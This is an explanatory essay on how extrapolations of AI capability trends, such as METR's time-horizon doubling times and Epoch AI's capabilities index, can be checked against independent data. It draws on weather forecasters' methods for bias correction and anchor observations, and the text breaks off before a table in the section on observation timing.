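# Checking Extrapolations of AI Capability Trends Against Independent Reference Data

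## What is extrapolated, and what an independent check is

Many forecasts of AI progress are extrapolations. A forecaster fits a curve to measurements of what AI systems could do in past years and extends it to a later date. The forecast model is the curve or other set of equations that produces the forecast. A systematic error in the measurements or the forecast model carries over into the forecast, and more measurements of the same kind will not reveal it. An independent check compares the forecast, or the measurements behind it, with data from another source. Weather forecasters have developed a theory of when such a check can correct a systematic error, and much of it also applies to AI forecasts.

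The best-known extrapolation in AI uses data from METR, a research non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and calculated the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and early 2025, that length doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new table based on a larger set of tasks, which gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

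A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in *T* days, so small differences in *d* compound quickly. Take Claude Opus 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic, which METR's January table puts at 320 minutes. Two years (730 days) of growth from there gives:

| Doubling time | Period fitted | Growth in two years | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019–2025 | 11.5-fold | about 61 hours, a week and a half of work |
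| 131 days | since 2023 | 48-fold | about 254 hours, a month and a half |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 295-fold | about 1,570 hours, more than nine months |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 26, though both come from METR and use essentially the same method. Most of the gap comes from the start date of the fitted line. In the January table, the doubling time over the whole series since 2019 is still 196 days, close to the 207 days in the paper's current version and the 212 in its first, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cites. The rest comes mainly from the change in tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR then increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, re-tested a smaller group of AI systems, and got 89 days. Over two years, that revision alone raises the implied growth from about 104-fold to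 295-fold.

People extend these lines a long way. Kwa and colleagues extended theirs to month-long tasks (167 working hours) and projected that AI would reach them in mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster recent trend continues. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extends METR's line to a full working year of 2,000 hours.

### Time horizon, benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index

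A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a time horizon of about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that this means GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact on the web. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. How long the AI system takes does not affect its time horizon. According to METR's running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

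An agent that succeeds half the time overall may be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons measured at 80% reliability are between a quarter and a sixth as long as those measured at 50%, though Kwa and colleagues found that they grow at nearly the same rate.

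A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real issues from open-source software projects such as Django, filtered so that a program can check each repair. A single benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that the best AI systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works around saturation by combining many benchmarks into one score per AI system, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each AI system has a single capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and that

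$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores, from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The approach resembles item-response theory, the statistics that estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers jointly from who solved what. On the scale in the paper GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, at 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 1, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of 50% and GPT-4 a score of 26%. (Epoch AI rescales the numbers for the published index.) A capability of 2.65 has no meaning away from this scale, whereas anyone can understand four minutes of work. Nguyen and Fithian see this as the price of combining so many tests.

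### Where error enters

A forecast such as "AI systems will do a month's work by 2029" can go wrong in the measurement of today's AI systems, in the curve used to extrapolate, or in the step from the measured quantity to the one the forecaster cares about.

Measurement has become harder as AI systems have improved. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to bound its ability from above. METR now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Few of the longest tasks have measured human times either. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or more, only five do, and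 the others rely on estimates. When METR changed the set of tasks, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

Even with perfect measurements, a forecast would depend on the curve used to extend them. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which assumes exponential growth, and reports that this fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. But release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential is a pattern METR found in past data, with no known mechanism that guarantees it will continue. Kwa and colleagues note that training aimed at agents and the automation of AI research could speed up growth, while limits on computing power could slow it. The forecaster also has to choose which period of past data to extrapolate. In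 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) weighed two periods by hand. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, recent growth looked as if it might be faster, and she settled on 24 hours. Within two months she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

It is also unclear how far a time horizon measured on METR's tasks applies to work in general. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained and scored by a program. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different absolute levels. The evidence is less clear for research work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),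 METR's November 2026 update, included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI systems can do on real research tasks. The figures do imply a time horizon well below 12 hours. But they come from different AI systems and tasks, and success was judged differently, so the size of the gap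 does not yet measure the extrapolation error.

Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty in their forecast to future changes in the trend and to generalizing from test tasks to real ones, but their published range of dates doesn't account for either.

### Bias and random error

Suppose a room is exactly 20 degrees, and a thermometer reads two degrees high. Its readings also scatter, typically by one degree either way. The average of ten readings will land within about 0.3 degrees of 22, and the average of a thousand within about 0.03. The extra readings remove nearly all the scatter in the average but don't reduce the two-degree error, so anyone who judges the thermometer by how well its readings agree will be very sure of a wrong temperature.

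The scatter is random error. It changes sign from reading to reading, and averaging *n* independent readings shrinks it in proportion to 1/√*n*. The two-degree error is bias, which keeps the same sign on average and so does not shrink when more data of the same kind arrive. Bias correction means estimating bias from reference data and removing it from a measurement or a forecast. Here, a few side-by-side readings with one good thermometer would be enough to make the correction.

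Published uncertainty bands on AI trends mostly describe random error. *The Customer Is the Builder* computes its bands by resampling AI systems from METR's list 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. This leaves out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, a limitation noted in the paper. Kwa and colleagues improve on this by resampling the tasks as well, but they can only draw from tasks that METR chose. If those tasks all share some property that makes them easier for AI systems than ordinary work, every resampled set will share it too.

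A bias does less harm if it multiplies every horizon by the same factor, because it then shifts the forecast dates without changing the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human working times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the arrival of month-long tasks by about 250 days at the slower rate and about 107 days at the faster one. That is tolerable for most purposes. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single horizon for the same reason, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises the horizons of all the AI systems together.

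A bias that changes over time is much worse. If the true horizon doubles every 207 days but the measurements overstate it by a factor that grows 1.5-fold a year, the fitted line will have a doubling time of about 155 days, and every point will lie neatly on it. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible bias of this kind, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from METR's public data. If METR happened to assign stronger people to the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the newest AI systems, whose horizons depend on long tasks, would get horizons that are too low. The real trend would then be steeper than the measured one.

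### What makes a reference independent

A reference measurement is one that forecasters trust enough to judge others by, and whose errors do not come from the thing they are checking. (Weather forecasters admit a few of these into their systems without correcting them, and call them anchor observations.) Trust is not sufficient on its own. Imagine a second thermometer from the same factory, which set both instruments against the same faulty standard. Both read two degrees high, and they agree perfectly. If measurement A equals the truth plus a shared error *c* plus its own error *a*, and measurement B equals the truth plus *c* plus *b*, then

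$$A - B = a - b$$

and *c* has vanished from the comparison, whatever its size. Agreement between two sources is evidence only against the errors that they do not share.

By this standard, much of the apparent confirmation in AI forecasting is weak. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes figures taken directly from METR's analysis, so it is not a second measurement. The reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian are stronger checks because they can catch statistical mistakes, like the one METR corrected in March 2026. But they rely on the same 228 tasks, so they can't show that METR should have chosen different ones.

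An independent check therefore needs different tasks, and the ECI largely meets this requirement because it combines dozens of benchmarks from many makers. Ho and colleagues convert growth in capability into a doubling time for horizons of around five months, but they fitted the conversion formula to METR's own data. The doubling time is therefore not independent of METR's data, although the growth in the index is.

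It matters to use different scorers because an automatic test covers only what its author thought to check. METR found that AI systems scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

Who makes the measurement also matters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Using an outside assessor may not be enough to achieve this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. One of the main published figures, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic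 using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's AI systems have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Readers outside both organisations can therefore check only part of the reasoning.

A reference can pass all of these tests and still fail as an independent check if the same cause pushes both measurements the same way. Developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for each success and works best where a program can verify the answer. Coding and mathematics benchmarks may therefore all show a speed-up that does not occur in other work, no matter who wrote them. Epoch AI gave this warning with its finding that several measures of AI capability have accelerated since 2024. Unlike another measure of the same kind, even a small workplace experiment with noisy results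 might settle whether the speed-up extends to other work, because its errors would have different causes.

The question is which outside data can reveal or correct the bias in an AI trend, and under what conditions. Weather forecasters had to answer the same question earlier for their own instruments and equations.

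## How weather forecasters correct a biased model with trusted observations

Weather services use numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a computer solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture on a grid covering the atmosphere. The equations and the grid make up the forecast model, and its results for any particular town tend to have consistent errors. *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) attributes some of these errors to the model's terrain, which doesn't match the real ground, and to local influences on the weather that the model may represent poorly. For example, a town in a valley might turn out colder than forecast on every clear night. Forecasters can correct an error like this fairly easily after the forecast has run. Correcting the observations that go into the forecast is much harder and depends on having a few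 observations they can trust.

### Model output statistics

The simplest method corrects the forecast model's output without changing the model. Forecasters pair past forecasts for a weather station with the station's measurements, fit a regression, and apply the fitted equation to each new forecast. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined this method, model output statistics (MOS), in a December 1972 paper. According to *MOS from 1972 to 2012* (Dallavalle, 2020), the US weather service was already using it in January 1972, when a MOS forecast of the chance of rain replaced the national forecast that forecasters had made by judgment.

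The equation is an ordinary linear regression:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 h_1 + \dots + b_J h_J$$

Here *ŷ* is the corrected forecast of what the station will measure. The *h*'s are predictors, such as the temperature and wind at nearby grid points, the time of year, or recent observations. The coefficients *b* minimize the sum of squared errors over the past data.

Take a single predictor, the forecast temperature, and four past days:

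| Day | Forecast (°C) | Observed (°C) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | +2 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | +5 |

Least squares gives *b*₀ = 0.7 and *b*₁ = 0.76. If tomorrow's forecast is 22 degrees, the corrected forecast is 0.7 + 0.76 × 22, or about 17.4 degrees. This is lower than the 18.5 degrees given by subtracting the average error of 3.5 degrees, because the forecast model overshoots more on warm days. On the four past days, the correction reduces the root-mean-square error (a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight) from 3.8 degrees to 0.7. This probably overstates how well the correction will work on new days, since a line with two free coefficients will usually pass close to the four points it was fitted to. Kalnay recommends holding back a tenth of the data, fitting the equation to the rest, testing it on the held-back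 tenth, and repeating this with other tenths.

In practice, these corrections greatly reduce forecast error. Kalnay reports a root-mean-square error of 5.36 K for raw 24-hour temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997 (one kelvin, K, is the same size as one degree Celsius). A regression with one predictor reduced the error to 2.67 K, but it was tested on the same days used to fit its coefficients. A version that updates its coefficients as each new observation arrives, and so uses only past observations, had an error of 3.07 K after a few days of adjustment. Full MOS equations, with more than ten predictors and several years of past data, had an error of 2.29 K.

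Model output statistics (MOS) also limits the error of long-range forecasts. Far enough ahead, a raw forecast is no better than a day of weather picked at random, and its mean squared error approaches twice the natural variance of the weather plus the square of the forecast model's bias. When a regression is fitted to such forecasts, their coefficients shrink towards zero because they have no predictive value, and the corrected forecast approaches the seasonal average. Its mean squared error then levels off at the natural variance of the weather, half that of an unbiased raw forecast.

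NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists several limits of MOS. MOS doesn't correct systematic errors that depend on the type of weather situation, and it can't account for changes to the forecast model. It needs the model's bias to be stable over time, so an upgrade to the model requires new equations fitted to a new set of past forecasts.

Forecasters using MOS also assume that the station's thermometer is right and attribute the whole average gap to the forecast. This is reasonable for a local temperature forecast, because the forecast is supposed to predict the station's reading. Forecasters can't assume that satellite readings are right.

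### Dee's identity

Satellite radiances improve global forecasts more than any other type of observation, according to *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler et al., 2025). A radiance is the strength of the radiation that reaches the satellite from the atmosphere in a narrow band of wavelengths, called a channel. To use it, forecasters calculate what the satellite would record if the forecast were correct, and compare this with the actual reading. The two can differ because of errors in the instrument or the calculation, both of which forecasters count as observation bias. They can also differ because the forecast is wrong.

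Dick Dee, who worked on this problem at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), wrote down what the comparison can reveal. In the notation of Dee, in *Detection and correction of model bias during data assimilation*, *y* is the observation, *x*ᶠ the forecast, *h* the calculation that turns a forecast into an expected reading, and *H* a linear approximation to *h*. Angle brackets mean an average over many cases:

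$$\langle y - h(x^f)\rangle \approx \langle e^o\rangle - \langle H e^f\rangle$$

The average gap between observation and forecast equals the observation bias minus the forecast bias. The true value cancels in the subtraction, as it did with the two thermometers from the same factory.

Suppose a satellite reads 2 K warmer than the forecast on average. The satellite could be 2 K too warm and the forecast unbiased, the forecast could be 2 K too cold and the satellite unbiased, or both could be too warm, the satellite by 5 K and the forecast by 3 K. More readings would not rule out any of these. Dee concludes that without a true reference, no general method can separate the forecast model's bias from the data's unless forecasters bring in independent hypotheses about both.

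Sometimes the source of a bias is easy to identify. Dee describes a microwave channel that responds to temperatures in the upper stratosphere, where the average gap between the measurements and the forecast model rose and fell by about 5 to 7 K over the year, with opposite timing in the two hemispheres. There is no obvious reason why an instrument that circles the whole Earth would err in opposite directions in the north and the south. The forecast model was notorious for seasonal errors at that height, and independent observations suggested that the channel was accurate, so Dee attributed the gap to the model.

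In another case the instrument was at fault. Hersbach and Dee (2014), in *Bias correction in data assimilation*, compare the same infrared channel on two satellites. On average, NOAA-14 read 2.0 K above the forecast and NOAA-16 matched it. Both were compared with the same forecast, so a forecast error couldn't explain the difference, and Hersbach and Dee attribute the 2 K to NOAA-14. The comparison proves only that the two instruments disagree by 2 K. It is plausible to infer that NOAA-16 is the accurate one, because otherwise it and the forecast would have to share the same error.

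The gap between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's record of real research tasks has the same form, and we can't tell from its size alone which of the two is inaccurate.

If forecasters mistakenly adjust a good instrument to match a bad forecast, they pull everything that depends on that instrument towards the forecast's error. Dee writes in *Bias and data assimilation* that when the source of a bias is uncertain, leaving it uncorrected may be the safest option.

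### Variational bias correction

The way observations enter a forecast makes the difficulty worse. Several times a day, forecasters combine new observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle, called the background. This procedure, called data assimilation, produces the analysis, which is their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and the starting point for the next forecast. MOS corrects the finished forecast, so a bad MOS equation spoils only its own output. But a bad correction to satellite data enters the analysis, carries over into the next background, and then influences how forecasters judge the next batch of satellite data.

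Until 2006, ECMWF staff estimated satellite corrections separately from the analysis, typically from two weeks of gaps between observations and background. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) had introduced a more automatic method in the 1990s, and ECMWF then adopted it too. Variational bias correction, or VarBC, estimates the satellites' biases and the state of the atmosphere in a single calculation. Each cycle goes as follows:

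1. Forecasters describe the bias of each channel by a formula with a few coefficients, *β*. A constant term covers a fixed offset, and further terms let the bias vary with, for example, the thickness of a layer of air or the angle at which the satellite is looking.
2. The computer takes the coefficients from the previous cycle as its first guess, and the latest short forecast as its first guess for the atmosphere.
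3. A quality check removes observations that lie too far from the background, even after correction.
4. The computer searches for the atmospheric state *x* and the coefficients *β* that together give the best compromise between the first guesses and the remaining observations.
5. The new state becomes the start of the next forecast, and the new coefficients become the first guess of the next cycle.

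The compromise in step 4 is the minimum of a cost function:

$$J(x,\beta) = (x_b-x)^T B_x^{-1}(x_b-x) + (\beta_b-\beta)^T B_\beta^{-1}(\beta_b-\beta) + [y-h(x)-b(x,\beta)]^T R^{-1}[y-h(x)-b(x,\beta)]$$

Each term in the formula is a squared distance divided by the error forecasters expect in it. The first term penalises departures from the background *x*_b, and the second penalises departures from the earlier coefficients *β*_b. The third penalises any disagreement with the observations that remains after the correction *b*. The matrices *B* and *R* hold the expected errors.

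The single-temperature version shows how the blame gets divided. Say the background is 10 degrees, the satellite reads 12, the earlier correction is zero, and every expected error is one degree. The cost is then

$$J = (10-x)^2 + \beta^2 + (12-x-\beta)^2$$

which is smallest at *x* = 10.67 and *β* = 0.67. A third of the two-degree gap goes to the background, a third to the satellite's bias, and a third counts as random error. Nothing in the data supports this division. It comes entirely from the assumption that all the expected errors are equal.

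We can now add ten thermometers on weather balloons, each also with an expected error of one degree, without allowing the computer to correct them. If all ten read 12 degrees, the minimum moves to a temperature of 11.83 and a satellite correction of 0.09, so the calculation has nearly replaced the background, which was wrong. If all ten read 10 degrees, the minimum is at a temperature of 10.09 and a correction of 0.96, and the correction would approach the full two degrees if the same disagreement continued over further cycles. The satellite reading is 12 degrees in both cases, so whether the computer treats it as information or as bias depends only on the balloon readings.

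In 2014, ECMWF used VarBC on about 1,500 channels from some 40 sensors, with about 11,400 coefficients, far too many to tune by hand. The method also adjusts to sudden changes. Dee describes a channel on the satellite NOAA-9 whose bias jumped in November 1986 and again in December, possibly because of solar flares. At first the quality check rejected most of the channel's data. The few readings that passed were enough for VarBC to begin adjusting the correction, and over the next few days the check accepted more and more of the data.

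The Met Office, the UK's weather service, switched its global forecasts to VarBC in March 2016. *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes* (Eyre, 2017) calls the impact very large, reporting that errors in one-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (roughly the middle of the atmosphere by mass) fell by 7.1% in the northern hemisphere and 5.9% in the southern. But the Met Office measured these errors against an analysis, and analyses also depend on bias correction, so some of the improvement could reflect closer agreement between forecast and analysis rather than greater accuracy.

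### Anchor observations

The balloons in the example provide anchor observations. In real forecasting, the classic source of these observations is the radiosonde, a package of instruments that a weather balloon carries up through the atmosphere.

*Further study of bias correction for satellite data at ECMWF*, by Auligné and McNally, tests how much VarBC depends on trusted observations. In a working forecast system, they lowered the forecast model's temperatures by 1 K at altitudes above the level where pressure is about 100 hPa. They then compared VarBC with an "offline" scheme that estimates the corrections before the analysis, using only the differences between the observations and the background forecast. The offline scheme treated much of the 1 K error as satellite bias and changed the satellite corrections to match, so the analysis hardly recovered. VarBC changed those corrections much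 less and made most of the adjustment to the analysed temperature instead. It did better because of the radiosondes, which disagreed with the altered forecast and which VarBC could not adjust. Auligné and McNally add that VarBC loses this ability without such observations.

They also deliberately added a 1 K error to one channel of one satellite. VarBC removed 40% of it in the first cycle, but the other 60% entered the analysis as a false change in air temperature. The correction was complete after five to seven days, though some of the resulting error remained in the analysis. The offline scheme did slightly better here because it always treats the forecast as correct, which it was in this case.

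Radiosondes also have biases. Sunlight warms the sensor, so daytime temperature readings in the stratosphere are too high, by an amount that depends on the equipment and the height of the sun. ECMWF corrects the readings in a separate procedure before they enter the analysis. An anchor can therefore be a corrected reading, as long as the correction doesn't come from the forecast it anchors.

This is difficult to arrange in practice. Dee describes Leopold Haimberger's effort to find artificial jumps in old radiosonde records, such as those caused by undocumented equipment changes. Haimberger's main reference was ERA-40, a reconstruction of past weather from a forecast model and historical observations. ERA-40 had false jumps too, including one of about 1 K in 1975 and 1976 caused by a mistaken bias correction of a satellite. Haimberger had to remove the errors in ERA-40 before he could use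 it, which he did by assuming that they were global while a radiosonde station's errors were local.

GPS radio occultation is closer to an ideal anchor. A receiver on a low-orbiting satellite picks up signals from navigation satellites as they sink below the Earth's horizon. The atmosphere bends and delays the signals, and scientists use the delay to calculate the density and temperature of the air. The measurement relies on a precise clock rather than a radiation sensor whose calibration can drift. Cucurull, Healy and colleagues (2012) explain in *GPS RO Observations As a Tool to Improve the Bias Correction* that the data need no bias correction and so keep the corrections applied to other satellites' data from drifting.

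In *Radio occultation observations as anchor observations in numerical weather prediction models* (2014), Cucurull-Ector, Anthes and Tsao tested radio occultation data as anchors in a full version of NCEP's assimilation system. They added the data over a three-month period and tracked the bias corrections for two other instruments, an infrared sounder on NOAA-17 and a microwave sounder on NOAA-15. With the anchors, the corrections became smaller and, they judged, more accurate, and more of the satellite readings passed the quality check. The corrections would be expected to shrink if they had previously been absorbing the forecast model's bias. But smaller corrections aren't necessarily better, and the higher pass rate partly reflects closer agreement with the background, because the quality check compares readings with it.

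Leroy and Rodwell (2013) observed that kind of absorption directly in an experiment with ECMWF's system. When they altered the calculation of expected radiances for one infrared channel, VarBC absorbed the change into that channel's correction, as it should. When they instead changed how the forecast model mixes air vertically, VarBC absorbed that change too, into the corrections of every type of data it was allowed to correct. Only the radio occultation data showed a trace of the new mixing, and it was barely detectable given the accuracy of the calculation.

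### How much of the forecast model's bias survives

John Eyre of the Met Office reduced the problem to one temperature. Eyre (2016), in *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems*, starts from the fact that a forecast model has a climate of its own. Without observations it would drift to an average state that differs from the real average by its bias, *b*_m. In each cycle the forecast moves a fraction *α* of the way there from the analysis it started from. The background bias *b*_b is therefore a blend of the analysis bias *b*_a and the forecast model's own:

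$$b_b = (1-\alpha)\,b_a + \alpha\, b_m$$

The analysis gives a weight *w*₁ to anchor observations, *w*₂ to bias-corrected data, and the remainder to the background. Assume that the anchors have no bias. VarBC adjusts the other data until they agree with the analysis on average, so once the cycle has settled, their bias is *b*_a, whatever it was before correction. This gives

$$b_a = (1-w_1-w_2)\,b_b + w_2\, b_a \quad\text{and so}\quad b_a = \left(1-\frac{w_1}{1-w_2}\right) b_b$$

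Next, divide the forecast equation by 1 − *α* and write *γ* for *α*/(1 − *α*), the rate at which the forecast model relaxes to its own climate. The equation becomes (1 + *γ*)*b*_b = *b*_a + *γb*_m. Substituting for *b*_a and rearranging gives Eyre's result:

$$\frac{b_b}{b_m} = \frac{\gamma(1-w_2)}{\gamma(1-w_2)+w_1}$$

To imitate the Met Office's global system, Eyre sets *γ* = 0.1, which corresponds to a relaxation time of about three days, and *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.2. The table keeps the total weight of the observations at 0.4 and changes only how much of it belongs to anchors:

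| Weight of anchors | Weight of corrected data | Share of model bias left in background | Share left in analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

Even with the Met Office's values, nearly 30% of the forecast model's bias remains in the background, which was more than Eyre had expected. The older method, which corrects the data to agree with the background, leaves 33%. Eyre stresses that the real figure will vary a great deal from place to place, depending on how dense the observations are and what share of them are anchors.

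Without anchors, the model's full bias remains, however many satellites there are. Suppose the satellites are perfect and the forecast model's climate is 1 K too warm. VarBC will add 1 K to every accurate reading. The corrected data and the background will both agree with the analysis on average, so the usual monitoring statistics will look good despite the bias. With anchors, forecasters could at least see that something was wrong, because the anchor readings would remain colder than the background.

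Eyre says that bias correction is not passive and reinforces the bias of the forecast model. In the formula, the weights appear only as the ratio *w*₁/(1 − *w*₂), which is the anchors' share of the weight not given to corrected data. Corrected data add no independent information about the average temperature, because VarBC has already set their average to that of the analysis. They are still very useful to forecasters for locating today's cold front. Bias correction does harm when an accurate observation is moved from the anchors to the corrected data, or when corrected data take weight away from the anchors.

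The same can happen with AI benchmarks. The time horizons that Ho and colleagues derived with a formula fitted to METR's data are corrected data in Eyre's sense. Converting a hundred more benchmarks this way would give horizons that match METR's on average, but it would not show whether METR's are right.

Weather forecasters have responded partly by looking for more anchor observations. *Radio Occultation Modeling Experiment (ROMEX)* (Anthes, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an international project to measure how much forecasts improve with a large number of additional radio occultation observations. Eyre also advises against letting satellite corrections depend on quantities that the forecast model gets badly wrong, such as cloud or land temperature, because the model's errors can then easily enter the corrections.

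Another option is to correct the forecast model. Dee and Ricardo Todling did this for humidity in a NASA system by estimating the background's average error from radiosondes and subtracting it before each analysis. The analysis then had almost no bias relative to radiosondes, as expected, since the correction used them. The bias of the six-hour forecast also halved, which is stronger evidence that the correction worked. Dee calls the need for unbiased observations the Achilles' heel of this approach. He also warns that a system that corrects the forecast model and the satellite data at the same time is more likely to attribute an error to the wrong one. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, 2023) reports that ECMWF has recently had more success correcting its forecast model in the stratosphere, where the bias is spread over large areas and so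 looks different from other errors.

Any of these corrections will shrink the average gap between forecast and observations, even if it corrects the wrong source of error. So Dee tests a correction by checking whether later forecasts improve, and doesn't accept a smaller gap as evidence that it is right. Later forecasts should improve if the correction removed a real error from the starting conditions, and get worse if the error was imaginary. Even this test can mislead, because an imperfect forecast model may drift back to its old bias from accurate starting conditions.

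## When a bias correction can be relied on

Dee's test of a bias correction is whether later forecasts improve, which forecasters can learn only after using the correction for some time. Theory can show in advance that some corrections will fail. Most of this theory applies wherever a few trusted measurements are used to correct many that are easier to collect, so it covers AI test scores as well as satellite data.

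### Overlap

Overlap is the degree to which a reference measurement and the measurement it corrects observe the same quantity under the same conditions. Francis and four co-authors, one of them Eyre, worked out what overlap does for VarBC. They assumed that the satellite's previous correction was right and the forecast biased, and calculated how much of the forecast's bias gets into the next correction. For a single temperature, observed by one satellite and one anchor, the result is

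$$\varepsilon_\beta = -K\,\frac{R}{B+R}\,b_b$$

Here *ε*_β is the average error in the satellite correction and *b*_b is the bias of the background. *B* and *R* are the error variances (the squares of the typical random error) of the background and the anchor. *K* is the share of the remaining gap that VarBC attributes to the satellite. The sign is negative because a forecast that is too warm makes an accurate satellite look too cold.

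An anchor leaves a fraction *R*/(*B* + *R*) of the bias, which is half if the anchor is as precise as the background and zero if it is perfectly precise. The benefit is a little smaller than this suggests, because *K* rises as the anchor improves. Suppose the satellite's error variance equals the background's and the earlier correction's is half as large. Without an anchor, 20% of the background's bias then leaks into the correction in one cycle. An anchor as precise as the background reduces this to 12.5%, and one with a quarter of the background's error variance reduces it to about 6%. Francis shows that even an anchor at every grid point leaves noticeable contamination unless the anchors are more precise than the background.

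When the anchor observes a different place or variable, it can help only if the forecast's errors in the two places are correlated. Without any correlation, the anchor has no effect on the correction. With some, what matters is whether the forecast has the same bias in both places. Let *d* be the number of degrees by which the system shifts its estimate at the satellite's location for each degree of forecast error at the anchor's. The bias that remains to contaminate the correction is then the bias at the satellite's location minus *d* times the bias at the anchor's. For *d* = 0.5, this gives:

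| Forecast bias at the satellite's location | Forecast bias at the anchor's location | Left without the anchor | Left with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 K | +1 K | +1 K | +0.5 K |
| +1 K | 0 | +1 K | +1 K |
| 0 | +1 K | 0 | −0.5 K |
| +1 K | −1 K | +1 K | +1.5 K |

In the bottom two rows, a good anchor makes the result worse because the system extends an adjustment to where it doesn't belong. Biases of opposite sign do occur, and Francis mentions a version of ECMWF's forecast model that was too cold between 100 and 10 hPa and too warm above that layer.

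For a check on an AI trend, complete overlap would mean that the trusted measurements and the ones being corrected cover the same AI systems, on the same tasks, with the same harness (the software that gives an AI system its tools, memory and instructions). If experts find that automatic tests overstate success on coding tasks by 20 points, subtracting 20 points from a score for legal work would require evidence that the tests err in the same way there.

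### Timing

A forecast model with a bias drifts further from the truth the longer it runs, so an early anchor and a late one meet different amounts of error. Fowler and colleagues extended the theory to observations spread over an assimilation window, the stretch of time whose observations forecasters analyse together. They distinguish three cases:

- If the anchor and the satellite observe at the same time, they encounter the same accumulated drift. A perfect anchor that observes the same variable then removes the contamination entirely.
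- If the anchor observes later, it also encounters drift that had not yet happened when the satellite took its reading. This extra part enters the correction with the opposite sign and can cancel some of the rest.
- If the anchor observes earlier, it misses the drift between its own reading and the satellite's. VarBC then has no way to tell this drift from a satellite bias.

They illustrated the cases with a single variable and a window of ten steps. At each step the forecast model multiplies the existing value by 1.025 and adds a bias of 0.01, and the background starts out 0.112 too high because of drift in the previous window. The satellite and the background have an error variance of 1, and the earlier correction 0.5. Putting these settings into their formula gives the following average errors in the satellite correction:

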